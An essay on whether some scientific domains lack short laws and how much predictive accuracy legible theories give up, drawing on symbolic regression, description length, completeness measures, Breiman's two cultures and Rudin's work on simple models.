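# Scientific domains that may have no compact law, and what legible theories cost in accuracy

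## Compact laws, legible theories and the cost in accuracy

A scientific law of the kind familiar from physics is a short rule that covers many observations. Johannes Kepler published one example, his third law of planetary motion, in 1619. The square of a planet's orbital period, T, is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis, a (half the long diameter of the ellipse), so T² = k·a³. The only constant, k, has the same value for every planet that orbits the Sun. An astronomer who knows a planet's period can work out the size of its orbit on paper.

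A neural network can also predict orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters and predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). The researchers then briefly retrained it to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that would reproduce those outputs. The search returned a different formula for each of five batches of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Newton's law makes the force depend on both masses and the distance between the bodies. One of the five formulas made it proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include distance.

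Many of the most useful predictions in science now come from models like that transformer. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists predicting protein structures, weather and material properties among the successes of deep networks, which often predict well "without using the explicit symbolic theories traditionally favoured in science".

Some scientists hold that many domains are too complex for a short theory, and that insisting on one means giving up accuracy for understanding. Others reply that the theories people can follow already achieve most of the possible accuracy, and that nobody can check or extend a prediction that nobody understands. The disagreement matters for AI systems meant to explain their predictions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed. If explaining predictions makes them much less accurate, users will have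 a lasting reason to prefer a system that doesn't explain its predictions.

### Short formulas and readable theories

A *compact law* is a rule that predicts many observations and fits in a few lines. A *legible theory* is one that a trained person can follow, check and reason from, whether or not it is an equation. An *opaque predictor* is a fitted model, usually a large neural network, that predicts well but nobody can read as an explanation.

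Researchers who look for equations in data often treat "compact" and "legible" as the same thing. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed 16 works in that field. All 16 tied interpretability to sparsity, meaning a short expression built from familiar functions. Only two also tied it to mechanism, meaning an understanding of what the terms stand for physically.

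To distinguish compactness from legibility, Rowan and Doostan imagine a program that recovers an equation for a substance spreading through a fluid. An engineer recognises most of its terms, which describe the substance drifting with the flow, diffusing and reacting. The last term, the concentration multiplied by the absolute value of its slope, is short, but nobody knows what it means. They compare this equation with a formula that another group extracted from data, for the energy that a stretchy material stores as it deforms. That formula fills a whole line with nested logarithms and exponentials, yet an engineer knows what quantity it gives and where it belongs in the theory of materials.

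In *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond (2025) looked for the best short formula for the energy field that may have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. The top-ranked formula, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), has six symbols, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to follow from any sensible particle physics.

Conversely, a long explanation can be legible. An account of how a virus enters a cell and multiplies there may run to several pages without an equation, and a biologist can still follow it and test each step.

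Rowan and Doostan define a model as interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured component of a model derived that way. By this standard Kepler's laws were not interpretable until Newton derived them some 70 years later. The definition is too strict for questions about accuracy, because an astronomer in 1620 could follow the third law, check it against Jupiter and reason from it. The law therefore counts as legible here, although it was unexplained. The definition is also too loose, because it admits a stored-energy function even when a full-sized neural network computes it, on the grounds that the function's role in the theory is clear. Such a network is, in the terms above, an opaque part inside a legible theory, since someone may know what it is for and still be unable to check how it arrives at its numbers.

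Legibility also depends on the reader. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, notes that a formula containing the dilogarithm function may look commonplace to a particle physicist but very strange to a fluid dynamicist.

### Searching for a formula

Kepler found his third law by geometrical intuition, using measurements Tycho Brahe had made with the naked eye. *Symbolic regression* uses a computer to find such laws in data. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers that fit best. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form. An early program called BACON, which King describes, rediscovered known laws by looking for ratios and products of measurements that stayed constant.

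PySR, which Cranmer presents, searches for formulas by something like selective breeding. It stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. It starts with a population of small random trees, then repeatedly draws a dozen, usually picks the fittest, and copies it with a change, such as replacing addition with multiplication, shifting a constant a little, or adding or removing a branch. Now and then it swaps branches between two trees. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Every so often the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants.

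This is fast on an easy problem. Hossain, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection*, gave a similar program the periods and semi-major axes of 13 bodies that orbit the Sun. It took about a minute of computing, and roughly 30% of the formulas it produced were rearrangements of Kepler's third law. The search was easier because the researchers had already picked out the two quantities that matter.

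A program that can keep adding terms can always improve the fit. A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points will pass through every point but usually be useless anywhere else. Programs therefore keep the most accurate formula they find at each level of complexity, which PySR by default measures as the number of nodes in the formula's tree. These formulas make up the *accuracy–complexity front*, the set of models that cannot become more accurate without becoming more complex.

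*Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a method that strongly favours short formulas. Its results have a complexity of 8 to 11, against 15 to more than 70 for competing neural methods, but on two standard benchmarks its R² is 6 to 14 points (out of 100) below that of the most accurate methods. In *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations*, Panja, Younes and Chakraborty (2026) found formulas competitive with deep networks at forecasting 132 chaotic systems, though only one step ahead. Neither result is strong evidence about domains that may have no short law, because the chaotic series all came from known differential equations and both benchmarks consist of problems with a known true formula. Any accuracy lost on them is therefore due to the search or its preference for short formulas.

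### Description length

The front offers several models, and choosing among them requires another criterion. Researchers often choose the "elbow", the point beyond which a slightly simpler model is much less accurate. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, object that this rule of thumb relies on two others, one for error and one for complexity. They prefer to measure both in units of information, as does Desmond.

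The idea is to imagine sending the data to someone else. The sender can transmit a formula first and then only the corrections, that is, the amounts by which the data depart from it. The *description length* is the total:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

A longer formula costs more to send and a better one leaves smaller corrections. The best model makes the sum as small as possible.

For example, a straight line fitted to 100 points might have a mean squared error of 1.0, and a parabola fitted to the same points an error of 0.9. Desmond assigns k·log(n) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) to a formula whose tree has k nodes and n distinct symbols. The line, θ₀ + θ₁x, has 5 nodes and the parabola, θ₀ + x(θ₁ + θ₂x), has 9. Both use four symbols (plus, times, x and "constant"). An approximation that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use adds ½·log(N) for each fitted number, where N is the number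 of data points and the noise level counts as a fitted number. The corrections take (N/2)·[log(2πE) + 1] nats, where E is the mean squared error. The table gives the results in nats for this case and for 1,000 points with the same errors.

| Data points | Formula | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Line | 13.8 | 141.9 | 155.7 |
| 100 | Parabola | 21.7 | 136.6 | 158.3 |
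| 1,000 | Line | 17.3 | 1,418.9 | 1,436.2 |
| 1,000 | Parabola | 26.3 | 1,366.3 | 1,392.6 |

With 100 points, the line is favored by 2.6 nats, or odds of about 13 to 1. The parabola fits better, but not by enough to offset the added length of its extra term. With 1,000 points, the parabola shortens the corrections by ten times as much while the length of the formula barely changes, so the parabola is clearly favored.

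The shortest description of a dataset depends on how much data there is, and it may not be the true law. Desmond found an example in the expansion of the universe. In the standard theory, the Friedmann equation gives the expansion rate. An exhaustive search found simpler formulas that gave shorter descriptions of the data, by 7.12 nats on one dataset and 4.91 on another, which correspond to odds of 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 in their favor. Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. The rival formulas behave almost identically over the limited range of the observations, so the simpler ones give the shorter description.

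Counting a theory's adjustable parameters can miss how flexible it is. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compared two economic theories of how people value gambles. Each has two adjustable parameters, but one can fit a far wider range of behaviour. When the data were simulated from the less flexible theory, criteria that only count parameters identified it 48% of the time, no better than chance. A version of description length that penalizes a theory for all the datasets it could have fitted identified it 99% of the time.

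### Completeness

Description length ranks models against each other. It does not say how far the best legible theory falls short of what anyone could achieve. For that, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the *completeness* of a theory:

completeness = (baseline error − theory error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. If the baseline's error is 10, the theory's error is 4 and the best achievable error is 2, then completeness is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. The theory captures three quarters of the possible improvement, and the remaining quarter is the *accuracy cost of legibility*, provided no other legible theory does better.

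The measure is useful because raw error can mislead. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete even though its mean squared error was 67.38. Most of that error was noise that no rule could have predicted from the same information. The best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that economic theories are also nearly complete for several other problems, including predicting the average rate of cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

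The weak point is the "best achievable" term, because nobody observes it directly. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it by table lookup. They collect many outcomes for each exact combination of inputs and predict the best single value for each combination. This works when the same lottery comes up hundreds of times, but not for weather, where no two days start out alike. Weather researchers have to use the best existing predictor, whose error may be well above the true minimum, so a completeness score measured against it is an upper bound. If a new network lowers the best error in the example from 2 to 1, completeness falls from 0.75 to 6/9, or about 0.67, although the theory has not changed. The score also changes with the choice of data and with any new measurement added to the inputs.

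Flexibility can also make a theory look better than it is. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that averages over everything a theory permits, so a theory that fits well at one setting of its parameters but badly at most others scores lower.

### Three situations behind a missing law

When a network beats every legible theory in some domain, the reason may be that no short law exists there. A telephone directory is like this, since nothing much shorter than the list itself will reproduce the numbers. Rowan and Doostan call the belief that nature reduces to a few principles an article of faith, and note that some complex systems have stubbornly resisted it. In such a domain the accuracy cost of a compact theory is permanent. (Proving that a domain is of this kind is a hard problem in itself.)

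In other domains, a short, legible law exists, but its consequences take too much computation to work out. The equations of fluid motion fit on a couple of lines, but no computer can follow every eddy in the atmosphere. A neural network trained on solved cases can often replace the calculation using a fraction of the computing power, typically with good accuracy as long as new cases resemble the training data.

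The remaining possibility is that a short law exists and nobody has found it. This is more likely than it may sound, because the search is so hard. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) counts about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label the 40-node tree of the longest formula in a common benchmark. Programs miss much shorter formulas too. Desmond gave six of them 100,000 noiseless points from the bell curve of the normal distribution. Only the exhaustive search found the curve in its simplest form, and one other program found a needlessly long version. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, describe a further difficulty with real, noisy data, which is that several formulas may fit equally well and imply different mechanisms. Still, any accuracy lost because a law is undiscovered would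 be recovered once someone found it.

We cannot distinguish these situations from a completeness score or from the success of an opaque predictor. The transformer that predicted orbits was opaque, even though orbits follow one of the shortest laws known. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, later found that a few general design changes determined what the network learned. They fed it continuous coordinates instead of dividing space into 7,000 bins per axis, and added noise during training. Given a long stretch of past positions, the network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited its input to the immediate past, it learned to represent Newton's forces.

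## The case for predicting without a short theory

Statisticians argued about accuracy and simplicity well before deep networks became the usual example. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures of statisticians. Both treat nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as survival. Data modellers assume a form for what happens inside the box, often a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then estimate the weights and interpret them as facts about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown, look for any procedure that predicts the output, and judge it by its accuracy on cases they held back. Breiman, who had spent 13 years as a consultant before joining Berkeley's statistics department, put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second.

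One of Breiman's consulting projects was to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Trained chemists could do this, but there were too few of them for the thousands of compounds the US Environmental Protection Agency sampled each year. Breiman built a decision tree, which makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time.

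People can read a decision tree from top to bottom. They can't do that with a *random forest*, Breiman's preferred method, which grows 100 or so trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote. These are some of the error rates he reported on new cases:

| Task | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
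| Classifying satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Identifying types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diagnosing diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". The accuracy gap between the two ranges from about 11 percentage points for handwritten digits to about one for diabetes. These gaps don't cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a legible model, since there may be a better legible model than a single tree, or a better predictor than a forest.

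### Learning from an opaque model

Breiman still wanted to understand nature, and he thought an accurate model was a better source of information about it than a simple one. His best example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Doctors had recorded 19 variables for each. Someone who guesses that every patient survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a weighted-sum formula that medical researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. If the forest is the best anyone can do, the completeness of the regression is (20.6 − 17.4)/(20.6 − 12.3), or about 0.39.

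The two methods also ranked the variables differently. The regression gave most weight to variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. To measure each variable's importance in the forest, Breiman scrambled one variable at a time and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, which were close substitutes for each other. He then ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone, and its error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables.

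So the opaque model led to a simpler, legible one with a completeness of about 0.59. This is weak evidence, because the improvement from 17.4% to 15.7% amounts to fewer than three patients, and Breiman picked variable 12 using the same data. But it shows how a forest can help someone who wants a readable formula.

Breiman also doubted that simple models reveal as much as they seem to. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression. Many of the resulting formulas usually fit almost equally well, while disagreeing about which variables are important. When he removed 2–3% of the data at random, he could get a quite different tree with nearly the same error. Anyone can follow such a tree, but there's little reason to believe its account over the others. (The statisticians David Cox and Bradley Efron both published objections to the essay, and Cox, in *Comment*,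 called its picture of mainstream statistics partly a caricature.)

### Language without a grammar

The Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made a similar case about language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They pointed out that one grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete, and argued that researchers should stop trying to write elegant theories and use more data instead.

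Their main example is the *n-gram* model, which is little more than a table of how often short sequences of words occur. To choose between "strong tea" and "powerful tea", a program looks up both and picks the more common one. In 2006, Google released counts for every sequence of up to five words in a trillion words of web text. The text was full of mistakes, but it was a million times larger than the carefully labelled collection researchers had relied on in earlier decades. Translation programs worked similarly, using huge tables of matching phrases. Their designers added general rules only where these worked better than memorised phrases, such as for dates and numbers.

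Halevy and colleagues argue that memorising can work even though the number of possible sentences is unlimited. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ five-word sequences, far more than any collection could hold. But they say people make only a limited number of distinctions in practice, so a billion or so examples can cover most of what a task needs. They describe a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions.

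"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" recommended working with words as they are, because abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. This part of its advice has not held up, since today's language models depend on such representations. Its broader case for learning from data instead of hand-written rules has held up better, since nobody writes a grammar into those models.

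### "Correlation is enough"

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that with enough data, scientists could stop proposing and testing hypotheses and use statistical programs to find patterns instead. Google ranked web pages by the links to them without knowing why one page was better than another, and he thought science could work the same way. His main scientific example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of previously unknown bacteria without knowing what they looked like or how they lived.

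Breiman wanted to know how nature works and thought accurate prediction was the best way to find out, whereas Halevy and colleagues thought any adequate theory of language would be long. Neither claim implies that scientists can do without theories. Even Anderson's example depends on a theory, because an unfamiliar stretch of DNA is evidence of a new species only to someone who already knows how DNA relates to species.

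Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies having said it and calls the statement silly. His example is a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips. Anyone who predicts about 50% heads from now on is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin. He claims instead that "complex, messy domains", especially those involving people, have no general theory as simple as F = ma, and that researchers with dense data in those domains should use flexible models.

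Prediction from data alone also has a mathematical limit. Hosni and Vulpiani (2020), in *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models*, consider a forecaster who searches the record for a past state close to the present one and predicts that what followed it will happen again. The length of record needed grows roughly as (L/ε)^D, where L is the range over which the system varies, ε is how close a match has to be, and D is the number of variables that matter. If a match has to be within 5% of the range, L/ε is 20, so the forecaster needs about 400 observations with two variables and 64 million with six, or about 175,000 years of daily records. Hosni and Vulpiani conclude that the method is useless beyond about six variables unless someone first works out which features matter.

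The limit applies to looking up past cases, and a neural network can do better if it learns structure that carries over from one case to another. Still, the limit is a reason to doubt that more data will always be enough.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known test of Anderson's idea was Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the real figures a week or two later.

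*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Google chose the search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with 1,152 data points, so some would match by luck or because they followed the seasons. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which peak in winter as flu does. Flu Trends then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. After Google revised it, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in early 2013, it predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed.

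Defenders of data-driven prediction can reasonably reply that improving on Flu Trends did not require a theory of how influenza spreads. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures beat Flu Trends, and that combining the two sources and regularly refitting the model did better than either source alone. Flu Trends lacked recent official data and regular recalibration, which a team with no interest in epidemiology could have supplied.

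I think the reply is right about the flu model but doesn't rescue Anderson.

The improved models worked because people knew that flu levels change gradually from week to week and that search habits drift, and they built those facts in rather than relying on the data alone.

### Frozen accidents

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a reason why some domains might have no short theory. In *Cryptographic Nature*, Krakauer (2015) argues that scientists want a minimal model to be explanatory, predictive and comprehensible, but struggle to get all three from one minimal model of a complex system. By explanatory, he means that the model connects with models of other phenomena, often at a smaller scale. A predictive model makes accurate predictions on new data, and a comprehensible one shows what causes what. The theory of electromagnetism meets all three criteria.

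He attributes the trouble to *frozen accidents*, chance events that permanently change how a system behaves. He illustrates them with a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind, all short. Under rule 240, for example, each cell copies its left neighbour, so any pattern moves steadily to the right.

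Now suppose the rule occasionally changes at random, from 240 to 241, then to 243. The system follows a simple rule at every moment, but predicting its later states from the starting row requires knowing when each change happened and what the new rule was. Over a million steps, recording one change takes up to 28 bits, about 20 for the time and 8 for the new rule. A thousand changes take up to 28,000 bits, and if the changes are random, no formula can remove most of that. Krakauer thinks evolution has left living things with a very long record of this kind.

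He accepts that some regularities hold despite the accidents. Physical constraints on metabolism, for instance, may limit how long an organism's genome can be. But a biologist can't work out the genome's sequence from those constraints.

Krakauer's argument is a good one against using compact laws to predict particular cases. It is weaker against legible theories, because it explains why a model might need to be long but not why nobody can read it. A long record can still be readable. A historian can follow a thousand events one at a time, and a geneticist can look up a single mutation and ask what it does.

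Krakauer observes in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (2023) that few mathematical theories in biology, anthropology or economics rival the numerical precision of physics. But a longer model wouldn't necessarily predict better, because most of the error may be noise, as it was for the theory of how people value lotteries.

In neuroscience, bigger models seem to have improved prediction. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction vs. Understanding* that deep networks predict neural responses far better than earlier hand-coded models did, but leave scientists with less understanding of the neurons.

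### Theories with billions of parameters

Sean Linehan writes in *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026, excerpted on Conffab) that physics succeeded with very short formulas, and people wrongly assumed the same approach would work for everything. Complexity science did find general patterns, such as power laws, but these describe only the overall shape of what will happen and are too vague to guide precise interventions. Linehan proposes that a large language model is itself a theory of human language use. It is far smaller than the system it represents, and people can use it to make predictions and explore what would happen if conditions changed.

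He suggests that such theories have two layers. The trained weights are specific to one system, such as an economy or a climate, and he expects them always to be vast. The architecture that learns the weights might be short and universal. Krakauer had made a similar distinction in his 2023 paper, under the name "Meta-Ockham". Natural selection works in essentially the same way for a bacterium as for a mammal, although the genomes it produces are long and very different. Similarly, a short training procedure can produce an enormous network.

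A short learning procedure is a scientific discovery, but it doesn't shorten the theory of any particular system. Someone who knows how natural selection works can't deduce the genome of a mouse, and someone with the code for a neural network can't use it to forecast until they have trained it on data.

Linehan's claim that the weights will always be vast is also hard to establish. A network that predicts well shows that a network of its size is enough, but a much shorter theory may predict equally well, as Newton's law does for the orbits that Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted. That transformer also makes it hard to call every good predictor a theory. It had not learned Newton's law, so it would have been a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the masses.

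Opaque predictors can also be useful for design, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in a published conversation. A chemist with a network that predicts the properties of compounds can search for compounds with a desired property without first having a theory of why they have it. The search is limited by how well the network predicts the properties of compounds unlike those it learned from.

### Which version survives

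Anderson's version fails because even the successful examples depend on theories about which data matter and why past patterns should continue. Breiman's version has held up much better. He argued that scientists should find out how accurately anyone can predict, and then study the accurate model for clues about nature. Many people would now cite AlphaFold, the network that predicts protein structures, to show how much accuracy this approach can gain.

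Systems shaped by many accidents of history, such as languages and genomes, plausibly have no short theory. A scientist who insists on a formula of a few lines for these systems should expect to lose accuracy on particular cases. Neither Krakauer's argument nor Linehan's establishes how much accuracy they would lose by insisting instead on a theory that people can read, however long it is.

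## The case that science needs legible theories and loses little by them

People who defend legible theories make two independent claims, which need different kinds of support. The first is that science aims to explain the world as well as predict it, so an accurate prediction that nobody can explain achieves only part of that aim. The second is that scientists seldom have to choose between explanation and accuracy, because a model they can understand usually predicts about as well as one they can't.

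### Explanation as a goal in its own right

David Cox and Bradley Efron defended explanation in their replies to Breiman. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference, quotes the central passages. Cox wrote that a model's fit, which is broadly related to how well it predicts, "is not the primary basis for model choice". He wanted descriptions of data that might also be causal. Efron wrote that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient", because most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. For instance, a doctor who can predict which hepatitis patients will die still has to find out what would save them.

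In *The Two Cultures*, written 20 years after the exchange, the statistician Robert Kass complains that Breiman used one component of science to mischaracterise the whole. Kass also thinks Breiman set statistical models an impossible standard by expecting them to represent well-established mechanisms.

The physicist David Deutsch sets a stricter standard in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for the facts. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A different goddess, or a different reason for grief, would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. Geometry leaves little room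 to change this explanation, which also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. By this standard a large neural network explains very little, since the same network could have fitted the opposite pattern of seasons just as easily.

Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses computers to design quantum experiments, worries about solutions that work but physicists can't understand. In *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Krenn and colleagues proposed that an AI system has gained scientific understanding only if it can pass it on to a human expert. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't follow. Biologists already have something close to this. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that it doesn't explain the underlying physics or the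 path the chain takes as it folds, so many people consider the folding problem unsolved.

The claim that explanation is a goal of science is about what people want, so no experiment could refute it. It is also compatible with using opaque predictors. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs the best forecast available and can wait for an explanation.

### How a true model can predict worse than a false one

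*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) separates two uses of statistics. Explanatory modellers use data to test a causal theory, while predictive modellers, like Breiman's algorithmic ones, want only accurate predictions of new cases. Many researchers assume that success at one implies success at the other. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those did any proper predictive modelling or testing.

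The two goals come apart because of how prediction error adds up. For squared error, the formula is:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model could predict from the same inputs. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many hypothetical repetitions of the study with fresh data. Variance is how much the predictions would vary between those repetitions, since each sample gives slightly different estimates. A researcher who wants the right explanation tries to remove the bias, while one who wants good predictions tries to reduce the total error and will accept some bias if that lowers the variance by more.

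Suppose that an outcome is a weighted sum of ten unrelated factors, plus noise with a variance of 1, and that each factor has an average square of 1. One factor has a large weight and the other nine have weights of only 0.1. The true model contains all ten. A rival model contains just the strong factor, so it is false, and leaving out the others gives it an average squared bias of 9 × 0.1² = 0.09. But each weight that researchers have to estimate adds 1/N to the average variance, where N is the number of data points. Shmueli's formulas then give these errors for new measurements at the same inputs:

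| Data points | Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | True (ten factors) | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 50 | False (one factor) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| 500 | True (ten factors) | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 500 | False (one factor) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 1.092 |

With 50 data points, the false model predicts better because that is too little data to estimate nine small weights well. The models tie at 100 points, and beyond that the true one predicts better. If the noise had a variance of 4, they would tie at 400 points. Shmueli lists conditions that favour the shorter model, including noisy data, small samples, weak effects from the omitted factors, and factors that closely track one another.

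A model that predicts better isn't necessarily truer, which is a good reason to treat explanation as a separate goal. But Shmueli doesn't conclude that theorists can ignore prediction. The best predictor, even if nobody can read it, gives them a benchmark for their theory, as it does in a completeness score.

### Evidence that legible models cost little

That example suggests why legible models might lose little accuracy when data are noisy, but it doesn't measure the loss, because both of its models are legible. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that the loss is usually small.

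Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One example is COMPAS, commercial software with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. A program that searches for the best short list of rules found three that did about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

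However, the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about what a large fitted model could do. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if the company published it.

Rudin's work on New York City's power grid is a better test. The team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from messy records, including dispatchers' notes and cable data from the late nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. Predictions then improved significantly. A comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit.

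Breiman had heard similar evidence. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, told him that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that it is the norm, and that Breiman saw a conflict because he compared complex models with poor simple ones. His decision trees came from a 1984 algorithm that uses rules of thumb to choose splits and doesn't search for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes by minimising:

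share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Rudin's simple models also include sums of curves, with one curve for each variable. A curve can show the risk of rearrest falling with age and then leveling off, which a straight line can't do.

This is a fair criticism of Breiman's comparison, but Rudin doesn't rerun it, so we don't know how much of the gap a better tree would close. Breiman's two largest gaps were for handwritten digits and printed letters, and Rudin would expect complex models to be more accurate at reading characters.

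### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a mathematical argument for why simple models should do well. Breiman had pointed out that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work this out. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in some large class that satisfies:

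error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Here the error is on the training data, and θ is a small tolerance, such as five percentage points. Imagine all the models in the class as points on a map, where the distance between two points is how much their predictions differ. The Rashomon set is a region of the map, and the simple models are dots scattered over the map. At least one dot must fall inside the region if every good complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, moving a short way across the map changes the error only slightly, and the region is wide enough to hold a circle of radius δ. If the region has room for several separate circles, it contains several simple models.

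Researchers can rarely check these conditions directly, so Semenova and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to random forests. To estimate the size of the Rashomon set, they sampled hundreds of thousands of decision trees up to seven levels deep and calculated what fraction came within five percentage points of the lowest error. In every dataset where that fraction was relatively large, all five models scored within about five points of one another. Where it was small, the models differed widely in some datasets but not in others.

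"Relatively large" here means about 10⁻³⁷% of the possible trees. If one model in 100 were good, a few hundred simple models scattered at random would almost certainly include a good one. At the fractions Semenova and colleagues measured, it would take more than 10³⁹ simple models. The argument therefore depends on simple models lying close to the good complex ones, and the size of the set of good models doesn't guarantee that.

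A gap of five percentage points can also be large. In Breiman's hepatitis data, logistic regression was 5.1 points less accurate than the random forest, and it missed more than half of the achievable improvement.

### Noise and the limits of the evidence

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, link large Rashomon sets to noisy data. When outcomes are noisy, complex models do badly on new cases, so analysts use simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

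This gives little reason to expect simple models to do well when there isn't much noise, as Rudin accepts. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave quite differently, but a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, and Rudin thinks that's because the answers there are nearly certain given the inputs. (Rudin does argue that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.)

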